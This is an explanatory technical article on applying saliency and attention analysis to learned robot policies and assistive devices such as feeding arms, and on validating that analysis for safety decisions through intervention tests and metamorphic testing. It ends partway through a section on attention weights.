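# Saliency and attention analysis for robots and assistive devices: how to apply it and how to validate it for safety decisions

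## What saliency and attention analysis is, and why it was proposed for robots

Saliency and attention analysis is a group of techniques for estimating which parts of its input a robot's learned control program relies on. The input may be camera images, joint-sensor readings, electrical signals from a user's muscles, or the words of an instruction. The usual product is a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by its estimated influence on the program's output. For a camera image, people normally view the map as a coloured overlay, with the strongest colour on the highest-scoring pixels. Computer-vision researchers first developed such maps to explain image classifiers. Others then applied them to programs that play video games, and more recently to robot arms. For prostheses, powered wheelchairs and other assistive devices, the analysis is still proposed more often than it is used.

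### How a learned policy produces movement

A policy is the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings, and sometimes an instruction, into movement commands. Engineers choose a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), and run a training procedure that tunes these parameters, rather than writing the policy's rules themselves. In behaviour cloning, the procedure makes the network's output match the actions of a person who demonstrated the task, often by steering the robot remotely. In reinforcement learning, the procedure tries out actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely.

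At each decision, the policy takes in recent camera images and proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joint angles, velocities and forces. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction, so one network can carry out many tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current VLA from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters. Its developers started with a network trained on images and text, then trained it further, largely on recordings of robots. The network first converts camera images and instruction words into tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a piece of the input. A transformer of 4 billion parameters, the type of network behind most language models, combines the tokens. A smaller transformer, the "action expert", then uses the larger one's internal activity to generate commands for the joints or for the hand at the end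 of the arm.

The policy is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, \ell_t)$ over sequences of actions for the next $H$ time steps, given the observations $o$ from the last $T$ steps and the instruction $\ell_t$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded action sequences more probable.

That sequence is an action chunk, meaning several actions issued from one query of the network. The robot often executes only the first part of a chunk before it queries the network again. One policy tested in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the two latest observations, predicts 16 actions and executes 8 of them. A saliency map computed at one query therefore concerns the whole chunk. Images that arrive during those 8 actions have no effect on them, so if a hand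 enters the workspace just after a query, the policy cannot react until the next one. Only a separate safety system could stop the arm sooner.

When a traditional robot fails, an engineer can inspect the equations for its geometry and control. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of the internals of several vision-language-action (VLA) models, reports that there is no principled way to find out why a robot running one fails, other than watching what it does. These models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a common set of simulated test tasks.

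### Equal success rates, different reliance

A high success rate can hide what a policy depends on. Zhuang and colleagues trained a physical arm to pick up a soft green toy and put it in a yellow cup. They made two versions of a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement. They trained the first on ordinary camera images with random cropping. For the second, they also computed saliency maps during training and blended unrelated pictures into the images, more heavily where the saliency scores were lower.

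In the original setting, both versions succeeded in all 20 trials. With different textiles as the background, the first version failed every trial, while the second succeeded in 75%. In a simulated task with a drinks can, two versions of another type of policy each succeeded in 97% of attempts, but new backgrounds cut that to 2% for one and 79% for the other.

The original success rates alone would not have distinguished the two versions. The first version's collapse shows that it depended on the background, but not how. The policy may have used the old surface as a landmark, or the unfamiliar texture may have made its estimate of the toy's position less accurate. An engineer would want to know which before the robot reached customers.

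*CUPID* (2025), a study of how to select training data for robots, describes a failure with a clearer mechanism. A robot arm learned to take a book from a shelf from demonstrations of two methods, each of which appeared more often with a particular background colour. When the background was white, the trained policy often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, and the top book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials. The researchers traced the failures to demonstrations that paired the white background with the horizontal pull, and success rose to 84% after they rebalanced the data.

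The white background is a nuisance region, a part of the scene that should not affect the action. Saliency analysis is meant to reveal reliance on such regions before a failure occurs. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one cup-stacking task, a VLA's decisions depended more on background, texture and shadows in failed runs, and more on the arm, the gripper and the cups in successful runs.

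### Saliency maps and three meanings of "attention"

Four families of methods produce the maps. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in each input value. Relevance propagation divides the output backward through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant until every part of the input has a share. Perturbation methods alter part of the input, such as by blurring it, and measure how much the output changes. Attention-weight methods take the attention weights a transformer already computes and treat them as importance scores.

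Maps from any of these families can be judged by their faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what drives the policy's output, and their plausibility, the degree to which they look right to a person. A map may have both, either or neither. Zhuang and colleagues saw the two differ in a simulated task where two arms hand over a hammer. Their simplest policy, which used only the current observation, had the maps closest to human intuition, but it succeeded in only 5% of attempts with new backgrounds. The diffusion policy had stranger maps and succeeded in 58%. The comparison is loose, since the diffusion policy was also far better in the familiar setting (89% against 46%), but it suggests that how sensible a map looks is a poor way to judge a policy.

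The word "attention" is a further source of confusion, because researchers use it for three different quantities.

In a transformer, attention weights set how much each token draws on each other token. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) compares two policies that pack whichever item the instruction names, using the weights from the item's name to the patches of the wrist-camera image. In the policy trained with the paper's new data, the weights concentrated on the hand soap, and the robot packed it. In the baseline, they fell inside the small box, and the robot packed chewing gum. After further training on the robot, the baseline knocked over or dropped the soap in 12 of 20 trials and went on to pack the gum in 6 of those. The other policy packed a wrong item in 3 of 20 trials before that further training and in none afterwards.

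Here the weights and the behaviour agree, but agreement on a few frames does not prove that the weights explain the choice. Zhang and colleagues object that attention weights show where a model focuses but don't establish that the action depends on that region. Later layers of the network may discard what an earlier layer gathered. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) reduced this problem by building a game-playing agent in which all image information had to pass through a single attention stage, so a weight near zero meant that little information came from that spot. They still cautioned that the maps do not necessarily fully explain a decision.

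The second quantity is an attention profile, which sums saliency over each named object or sensor and gives its share of the total. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use "attention" in this sense in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For the video game Pong, they add up the scores of all the pixels that form the paddle, and separately those that form the ball. The scores can come from gradients, relevance propagation or perturbation, so an attention profile can be computed without attention weights.

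The third is human gaze, which is measured in people. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used eye-tracker recordings of expert players to model where a person would look in six Atari games, and compared these predictions with the saliency maps of trained agents. The average correlation rose from 0.17 for untrained networks to 0.32 after training, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Gaze is an incomplete record of human attention because a player can keep an object in mind without looking at it. Guo and colleagues therefore treated a player's gaze on an object as enough to show that it mattered, but did not conclude that objects the player didn't look at were unimportant.

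### From Atari games to a proposal for robots

The proposal to analyse robots this way grew out of work on agents that play Atari games. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found earlier gradient-based maps of such agents hard to read, so in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* they blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured the change in the agent's output.

In their most relevant experiment, the researchers added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make, and trained one group of agents on those frames. A control group trained on frames in which the same pixels held random values. All the agents scored at or above human baselines. The researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play, but they could do so from the saliency maps in all three games. This was a favourable test, since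 they had planted the cue and knew where to look, but it posed the same problem as the robot arm that succeeds until someone changes the tablecloth.

Many papers then used such maps to describe what agents were doing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed these descriptions and found that all of them were about Atari games. Beylier and colleagues report that, in this survey, only 7% of the claims had been verified experimentally.

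Beylier and colleagues responded in November 2025 with a procedure that pairs attention profiles with tests of behaviour, and found that agents with similar scores could rely on different objects. Besides games, they studied a simulated human arm with 26 muscles that presses buttons and parks a remote-controlled car with a joystick. They chose the arm because, like robots and assistive devices, it must combine several senses. They did not test a physical robot or an assistive device, but they suggest in one sentence near the end of the paper that extending the tools to robotics and assistive systems could make these "high-stakes domains" easier to interpret.

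Robotics researchers have carried out part of that extension on their own, as the toy, cup and soap experiments show. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which traces its method to early perturbation and saliency studies, argues that recent work on the internals of VLAs still does not measure when a robot needs each type of input during a task, or how that input affects later movements and, through them, the task's success or failure.

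### Why robots and assistive devices are high-stakes

An Atari agent that relies on the wrong pixels loses points, but a robot that does so can hit someone working nearby. *HABIT* (2026), a project that trains VLAs to work beside people, reports a test condition in which the policy avoided a collision in 44 of 46 events where its movements conflicted with a person's. That would be an excellent result in a game, but on a shared workbench the other two events still need to be explained.

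Users of assistive devices often can't step back from a device that behaves oddly, as a warehouse worker usually can from a robot. An exoskeleton is strapped to its wearer's legs, a wheelchair carries its user wherever it goes, and a person who needs a feeding arm may be unable to turn away from the spoon. Some errors, such as a fall on the stairs or hot soup on skin, also can't be undone. Contact sensors help only in part because they respond after contact has occurred. Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* reports that the home robot SeeLight S1, from the Chinese firm GigaAI, has sensors that should freeze it the instant it touches a child or a pet. An analysis that showed beforehand that a robot's policy relied on the wrong inputs would be very useful here, provided it was faithful. A misleading map could cause harm by persuading someone to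 approve an unsafe policy.

### Learned policies in use in late 2026

Learned policies have reached commercial robots, but only a small share of them. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Worldwide sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods or clean floors, were almost 250,000 that year, according to the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Neither release includes a count of robots that run learned policies.

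Humanoid robots give a rough idea of how widely general-purpose policies are deployed, since much of the current work on these policies aims at them. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025. According to the International Federation of Robotics, most applications remain specialised and often require a person to operate the robot remotely. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that many buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data to improve their AI models. Carmakers' pilots involve single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per company.

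The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan a larger deployment of up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In June 2026, Robot.com began selling the services of R-noid, a two-armed robot on wheels that runs on the VLA π0.7, according to its announcement, *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026). The company lists healthcare among its target industries, but the jobs on offer are kitchen help, packing, picking, folding and hosting, none of which involves handling a patient.

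SUCCESS's *Home Robots Are Here* reports that the humanoid home robot Neo is shipping to early adopters in the United States and that another model, Panther, is reportedly shipping at 100 units a month. Neo completed no task fully autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, and an employee of its maker steers it through a virtual-reality headset for complex chores. This complicates any safety record from these homes, because a run steered by a person is not evidence of how the robot's own policy behaves.

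Even less data is available on assistive devices. The International Federation of Robotics reports that sales of medical robots grew by 19% in 2025, but its summary gives no separate figures for prostheses, exoskeletons, wheelchairs or feeding arms, let alone those with learned policies. It is therefore uncertain how many people already depend on a learned policy to walk, grasp or eat. The federation warned in January 2026 that AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight of robots both more complex and more necessary.

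## Stating the safety decision before choosing a method

Whether a saliency map is good enough depends on what it will be used for. An engineer looking for bugs can use a map that is often wrong, because a false lead only wastes an afternoon. But if a manufacturer approves a feeding arm based on the same map, the arm may injure someone.

The group that drafted IEEE P7001, a standard on the transparency of robots and other autonomous systems, sometimes found it hard to foresee what people would want transparency for (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021, *IEEE P7001*). When it could not identify a purpose, the group struggled to decide what to require or how to measure compliance.

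### How the decision sets the value of a map

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a way to calculate what an explanation is worth. They describe a decision by the available actions $a$, the possible states of the world $s$, the probability of each state, and a utility $u(a,s)$ that scores each action in each state. A piece of information $v$ is worth the improvement it allows in the expected score:

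$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

The left-hand term is the average score of someone who sees $v$ and then picks the best action. The right-hand term is the best score available without seeing $v$.

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm uses a learned policy to spoon food to a person who cannot feed themselves. One in ten candidate policies relies on the user's clothing to find the mouth. Releasing such a policy causes 100 units of harm, and holding any policy back for more tests causes 5. Without a map, the manufacturer does best to hold back every policy, because releasing them all would cause an average of 10 units of harm per policy.

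If a map flags 80% of the policies that rely on clothing and wrongly flags 20% of the others, the manufacturer can hold back the flagged policies and release the rest. Using the map this way lowers the average cost by 1.7 per policy, to 3.3.

If the likely harm is an eye injury, counted as a loss of 1,000 units, the same map has no value for the decision. About 1 in 37 unflagged policies still relies on clothing, so releasing one leads to a loss of 27 units on average, and the manufacturer would hold back every policy whatever the map showed.

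General scores for map quality leave all of this out. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate explanations, argues that qualities such as stability are hypotheses, and that researchers must show they matter for a specific task. For example, a program that stops the feeding arm needs a signal that stays steady from frame to frame, but an engineer may prefer a map that flickers if the policy switches between landmarks.

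Stating the decision first can also make it clear that a direct test would work better than a saliency map. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. They proved that for model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who has only these scores cannot count on doing better than random guessing when judging whether the output responds to a given input. Even a score of zero does not establish that the input is irrelevant. They propose changing the input many times and recording the output instead. The theorem covers the worst case across all the models in a class, so the scores may work better on a particular robot, but the manufacturer would have to demonstrate that.

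### Five uses and their requirements

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sets out who needs an explanation of a learned system, why and when. Asking similar questions about saliency maps on robots leads to different requirements for five uses.

| Use | Who decides | How fast | What a wrong map would cause | Properties it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
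| Debugging during training | Engineer | Hours to days | Time lost on a false lead, or a fault that stays hidden until a later test | Better leads than guesswork; low cost over many images |
| Approving a release | Manufacturer's safety team, and a regulator where the law requires one | Weeks to months | An unsafe policy reaches users, or a useful device does not | Faithfulness confirmed by intervention; a known error rate; the same result when someone repeats the analysis |
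| Stopping or correcting a robot at run time | Runtime monitor, within limits that engineers set | Fractions of a second | A missed hazard, or a needless stop that may itself be dangerous | Guaranteed speed; known rates of missed and false alarms; stability between frames |
| Investigating an accident | Investigator | Weeks to months afterwards | The wrong repair, with the real fault left in other devices | Faithfulness for the exact inputs and policy version involved; repeatability |
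| Informing an operator or user | The person who controls or depends on the robot | Seconds during use, longer beforehand | Misplaced trust, or refusal of a safe action | Intelligibility and faithfulness together; speed during use |

Debugging is the most established of these uses in machine learning. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that the main audience for explanations was engineers and data scientists rather than end users. They used explanations of single outputs to audit models before deployment. For robots, *DTP* (2026) reports a strong correlation across several VLAs between attention on irrelevant image regions and failed tasks. If the map for a failed run shows bright patches on the tablecloth, the tablecloth is therefore a sensible first thing to check. However, the failure may have caused the misplaced attention, since a run that is already going wrong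 may also shift attention to irrelevant regions. The engineer can test whether the tablecloth matters by changing it and running the task again.

Whoever approves a release needs that answer first. McDermid and colleagues describe two networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. They applied DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a neutral reference input. Age and gender scored almost zero in one network and higher in the other. The researchers think regulators should see such differences, which the similar accuracies did not reveal, but they warn against concluding that the first network is less biased. A regulator would need further tests to determine that. The manufacturer also has to know how often the method misses a real dependence. It can estimate this by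 planting known cues in training, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels.

Many methods are too slow to use at run time. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a robot arm that people with motor impairments used in a cafeteria, in offices and in one user's home. A safety program checks the system 60 times a second, and the arm stops if no all-clear arrives for half a second. McDermid and colleagues' DeepLIFT results took one to two minutes on a modest computer, which is fast enough for an investigator but too slow to trigger a stop. Stopping can also cause harm, because the utensil may be in the user's mouth, so false alarms matter as well as missed hazards.

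An accident investigator has time for slow methods and repeated interventions, provided the robot recorded the data these require. To meet the second level of transparency for investigators in the draft of P7001, a robot must keep a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. For a learned policy, the manufacturer should also keep the exact version of the network. If it is a diffusion policy, the log must also include its random starting numbers, because without them the investigator may analyse a different movement from the one the robot made.

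Users often want answers that a heatmap cannot give. Winfield and colleagues imagine someone asking a care robot what it would do if they fell down, which is a question about a future situation, not the current image. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations delivered during a journey would help drivers of automated cars. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. A simpler display can still help. In Nanavati and colleagues' home trial, the user checked how reliably the system detected his face before letting the arm approach on its own. When poor lighting made the detections unreliable, he steered the arm himself because he did not want it near his eyes.

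### Turning a hazard into a testable claim

The manufacturer of the hypothetical feeding arm might want to tell a regulator that "the policy looks at the mouth". Nobody could test this claim, because it doesn't define "looks at" or specify which images it covers and how much looking is enough. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's inner workings must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A more exact claim, such as "at least 60% of the saliency falls on the mouth", is falsifiable but is still weak evidence of safety, because the other 40% might fall on a collar that causes the policy to steer the spoon off course.

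It is better to start from the injury and work backwards. A feeding robot's spoon could hit the user's eye or cheek, perhaps because the policy learned to find the mouth partly from the collar or the pillow, which looked the same in most demonstrations. If so, a different shirt would shift the spoon's path. The manufacturer can test this by changing the shirt and measuring how far the path shifts.

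The permitted shift should come from the geometry of the task. Suppose the open mouth leaves 15 mm to spare on each side of the spoon. The engineers reserve 5 mm for a misaligned camera and 4 mm for the arm's error even with familiar clothing, which leaves 6 mm. The claim to test is then that, with the head in the same position, changing the clothing, bedding or wall to any item on an agreed list moves the spoon tip by less than 6 mm during the last 10 cm of the approach. The engineers must also repeat the run with nothing changed. If the path still varies by 6 mm, the test cannot isolate the effect of the new item.

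Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, have tested claims of this form on simulated robots. Metamorphic testing compares two runs of a program, so the tester does not need to know the single correct output. If $\tau(E)$ is the robot's path in the original scene and $\tau(E')$ its path after an irrelevant change, such as a distant extra object or slightly different lighting, the test requires

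$$d_F(\tau(E), \tau(E')) \lesssim \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance and $d_F$ is the Fréchet distance. If two people each walk along one of the paths, at any pace but without turning back, $d_F$ is the length of the shortest rope that could join them throughout.

A policy that always sends the spoon to the same spot would pass this test perfectly. Valle and colleagues therefore add a test in which the target moves by $\Delta p$ and the path has to change by a proportionate amount:

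$$\alpha\lVert\Delta p\rVert \lesssim d_F(\tau(p), \tau(p+\Delta p)) \lesssim \beta\lVert\Delta p\rVert$$

A policy fails the lower bound $\alpha$ if it ignores the move and the upper bound $\beta$ if it overreacts. The feeding arm needs both tests, with the user's mouth as the target.

Valle and colleagues applied five such relations to five VLAs in 9,320 pairs of runs. They conclude that developers should combine these tests with checks of task success, since the two reveal different failures. Two matching runs can both be wrong. The Fréchet distance also does not measure timing, so a spoon that follows the right path much too fast would pass. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate limit on speed.

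Some changes should stop the movement altogether. Before designing the feeding robot in *FEAST* (2025), Jenamani, Silver and colleagues interviewed people who need help with eating. One participant said that if they turned their head to look at something, the robot should not try to feed them in that position. Learned policies can fail badly at stopping when they should. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), after the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, a policy trained to pick it up still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. The list of irrelevant changes needs similar care. It should include a new wall colour but not a caregiver's hand reaching across the user's face, even though both could be called "background".

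Once the claim is about the spoon's path, the manufacturer can test it without computing a saliency map. The map is still useful for choosing tests, because nobody can try every combination of shirt, pillow, lamp and face. A bright patch on the collar is a reason to test different collars first, but collars still need testing if the map shows them dark.

### Hazards that the analysis cannot address

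A policy can locate the right object and still act wrongly. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another in simulated scenes and recorded where the robot first closed its gripper. In the VLA π0.5, the attention weights from the object's name shifted to the object's new position, where their share rose from 0% to 30% for a wine bottle. But the arm reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, and mostly went to where the object had been during training.

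The researchers then blocked the two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object 29 times. Blocking the route from the instruction to the image tokens reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route to the action tokens raised it to 64. The policy was using the object's new position, but a remembered location usually overrode it. The feeding arm could fail in the same way, moving the spoon to where mouths were in the demonstrations even though the map is centred on the mouth. The test that moves the mouth would catch this failure even if the map looked reassuring.

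*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a related failure in which a policy chooses the wrong object and then follows it accurately as it moves. A saliency map would show the policy relying strongly on a real object in the robot's path, which looks sensible unless the reader checks that object against the instruction.

Other failures occur after the robot has perceived the scene correctly. *Bring My Cup!* (2025) tested a system that highlights a user's own belongings in the camera image to help a VLA pick the right one. In 49% of the failures on a physical robot, the highlight was on the correct object in every relevant view, but the robot still failed, for example because of a tight grasp or a collision in clutter. The proportion of such failures depends heavily on the policy. In one set of 20 trials in *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed every time by performing the wrong step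 or choosing the wrong object. The paper's own policy mostly identified the right object, and its remaining failures were mostly at contact and placement. An engineer can sort failures this way from recordings in a few hours to see whether saliency analysis is likely to help.

Force is a separate risk, because a spoon can reach the right place and still press too hard. Nanavati and colleagues' arm stops if it measures more than 1 newton while approaching the face. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3D-printed spoon holder that snaps at about 65 newtons, a limit taken from a safety standard for robot contact with a human face. Because the holder is mechanical, it works even if the software has crashed, but it was designed for sudden impacts, not slow pressure.

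Saliency analysis can also miss sensor faults. During Nanavati and colleagues' home trial, the camera shifted because a screw hole in its housing had been damaged in transit. They calculate that an error of 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, could put the fork 5 mm off centre, enough to make food roll away. A saliency map could still have been centred on the right piece of food, because the error arose in converting the food's position in the image into a position for the arm. In the same trial, reflections on the user's forehead caused false face detections. Saliency analysis would have had a better chance of catching this fault, because a map of the face detector might have highlighted the forehead. The user solved the problem by having a caregiver put a cap on his head.

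## Computing a saliency map for a robot's control policy

### Choosing the output to explain

A saliency map explains one output, so the engineer first has to decide which output to explain. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a paper on language models, notes that the gradient methods it reviews all explain a single number, such as the score of one word. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class, but a robot policy outputs many numbers at once. The version of π0.5 that Zhang and colleagues analysed in *Embodied Interpretability* predicts 16 actions per query, each with seven joint angles and a gripper command, for a total of 128 numbers.

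The engineer should compute the saliency map only for the policy outputs that the robot uses. The policy in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) generates 50 steps of 32 numbers, or 1,600 in all, but the robot executes only 5 steps of 7 numbers, or 35, before it queries the policy again. A map for all 1,600 would mostly concern padding and movements that never happen.

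Explaining one command suits a narrow question, such as what made the gripper close. It works less well for a single joint, because several joints together determine where the hand goes. Explaining the whole action vector catches any change, but it adds up quantities that aren't comparable. A one-degree turn at the shoulder usually moves the hand much further than the same turn at the wrist. For the hypothetical feeding arm, the engineers could convert the executed part of the chunk into a path for the spoon tip and explain the tip's sideways displacement, since their 6 mm limit applies to the path. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, did something similar for robots that choose between moving forward, turning and stopping. They calculated where the chosen moves would leave the robot, then scored changes in its position and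 heading.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, reduced a whole chunk of $K$ actions to one number:

$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k, \qquad s = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert + \epsilon}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the average action, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the direction of $u$ fixed during the gradient calculation. The gradient of $s$ shows which pixels support moving further in the direction the policy chose. This score is unsuitable for the feeding arm, because a collar that only pushes the spoon sideways would have a gradient of zero. Opposite movements within one chunk also cancel out in the average.

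A policy trained by reinforcement learning often has a second output, the value estimate, which predicts future reward. Greydanus and colleagues computed saliency maps for both outputs and found that they generally depended on very different regions of the image. In Space Invaders, the policy's map highlighted the next alien to shoot, while the value map still highlighted one that the agent had just destroyed. The policy's map is the relevant one for a decision about how a robot moves, and behaviour cloning normally produces no value estimate.

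### Policies that start from random numbers

π0.5 and many other current VLAs generate their actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) gives a compact definition. Training mixes a demonstrated action chunk $a^0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$a^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,a^0 + \tau\,\varepsilon$$

and the network learns to predict the difference $\varepsilon - a^0$ from the mixture, the noise level $\tau$ and the observation. To act, the policy starts from pure noise at $\tau = 1$ and uses these predictions to work back to a clean chunk at $\tau = 0$, often in ten steps.

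A policy that starts from random noise can produce different movements from the same image. If an engineer hides part of the image and also draws new noise, the change in the action mixes the two effects, and every region appears to matter. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this in its study of π0.5 by giving the altered and unaltered policy the same starting noise. Some programs also add noise at every step, and the engineer has to reuse that noise too.

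Even with the noise fixed, the comparison isn't exact, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Zheng and colleagues found that when the same policy was executed twice, one execution succeeded and the other failed in 7% to 11% of runs. The engineer should first measure how much the action varies with nothing hidden, and ignore any effect smaller than that. A map computed with fixed noise explains only one of the movements the policy might have made, so the engineer should repeat it with several noise samples.

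### Gradients and relevance propagation

The simplest map is the gradient of the chosen output $y$ with respect to the input $x$:

$$S(x) = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right|$$

The engineer runs the policy once (a forward pass), then works backward through the network to find how fast $y$ would change with each pixel value (a backward pass). The engineer then combines the colour channels and rescales the result to produce the map.

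A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to the input. If the spoon's path depends on whether the user wears a collar, slightly brightening the collar's pixels may have almost no effect, and the map will be dark there. Greydanus and colleagues also note that changing an image along the gradient tends to produce images unlike anything the agent would see.

Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad reduces this by averaging the gradients of $N$ noisy copies of the input:

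$$S(x) = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x+\eta_i}\right|, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies and $\sigma = 0.1$. Integrated Gradients, one of the two methods in Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, instead averages the gradients at $N$ points between a corrupted input $x'$ and the real one:

$$S_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{n}{N}(x-x')}$$

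Makowski and colleagues found that these maps were diffuse for navigation models, perhaps because the gradient fades as it passes back through a large network. Flow matching lengthens that path further, since the gradient must also pass back through every denoising step.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes each unit's share of the output down to the layer below:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

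$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, often the activity of $i$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a unit with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 3 and 1, its two inputs get relevances of 0.75 and 0.25.

Negative contributions complicate this, because the sum in the denominator can come close to zero. The $\alpha\beta$ rule therefore divides the positive contributions $q^+$ and the negative ones $q^-$ separately:

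$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{q_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{q_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}^{-}}\right) R_j$$

Beylier and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ for games, where all the values were non-negative, and $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ for the simulated arm, where some were negative. They used a third rule for the first layer. These choices affect the map, so anyone who reports the map should state them.

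The engineer also has to choose a reference value for a continuous command, because the method divides up the command's difference from that value. In the simulated arm, an output of zero leaves a muscle's activation unchanged, so zero was a natural reference. For a joint-angle command, zero degrees is just another pose, so it is probably better to explain the command's difference from the joint's current angle.

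Relevance propagation worked well on Beylier and colleagues' small networks, but large transformers are harder to analyze this way. *AnswerMap* (2026), a study of vision-language models (networks that answer questions about images), cites a test on transformer image classifiers in which plain relevance propagation did little better than chance.

### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues blend the image $I$ with a blurred copy $A$, using a soft-edged mask $M$ centred on pixel $(i,j)$, and measure how much the policy's output $\pi$ changes:

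$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M, \qquad S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I')\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In their games, $\pi$ was the list of scores for the possible moves, and for a robot it would be the action vector or the spoon's path. They centred the mask on every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 image, which takes 256 passes, and then enlarged the resulting map to full size. Because the formula squares the change, a patch that moves the arm twice as far scores four times as high.

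This method can miss information that the policy gets from more than one source. If two cameras see the user's mouth, blurring it in one image at a time may not change the policy's output, and the mouth will then look unimportant in both maps. Memory has a similar effect. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the newest frame, and their agents could remember earlier ones.

*AnswerMap* distinguishes whether a region is necessary, which blurring tests, from whether it is sufficient. Its method gives a vision-language model one strip of the image at a time, with a yes-or-no question about whether the strip contains the target. Eight rows and eight columns produce an 8 × 8 map in 16 passes. A robot policy can't output a yes or no, but an engineer could hide everything except one strip and check whether the action stays the same.

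### Reading attention weights

In a transformer, each token has a query vector and a key vector. The attention weights depend on how well the queries $Q$ match the keys $K$:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the softmax makes each token's weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. A layer computes several such matrices in parallel, one per head. To make a map, the engineer picks a layer and a head, takes the weights from the action tokens to the image patches, averages them over the action tokens and arranges the result on the image grid. In a flow-matching policy, the engineer must also pick a denoising step.

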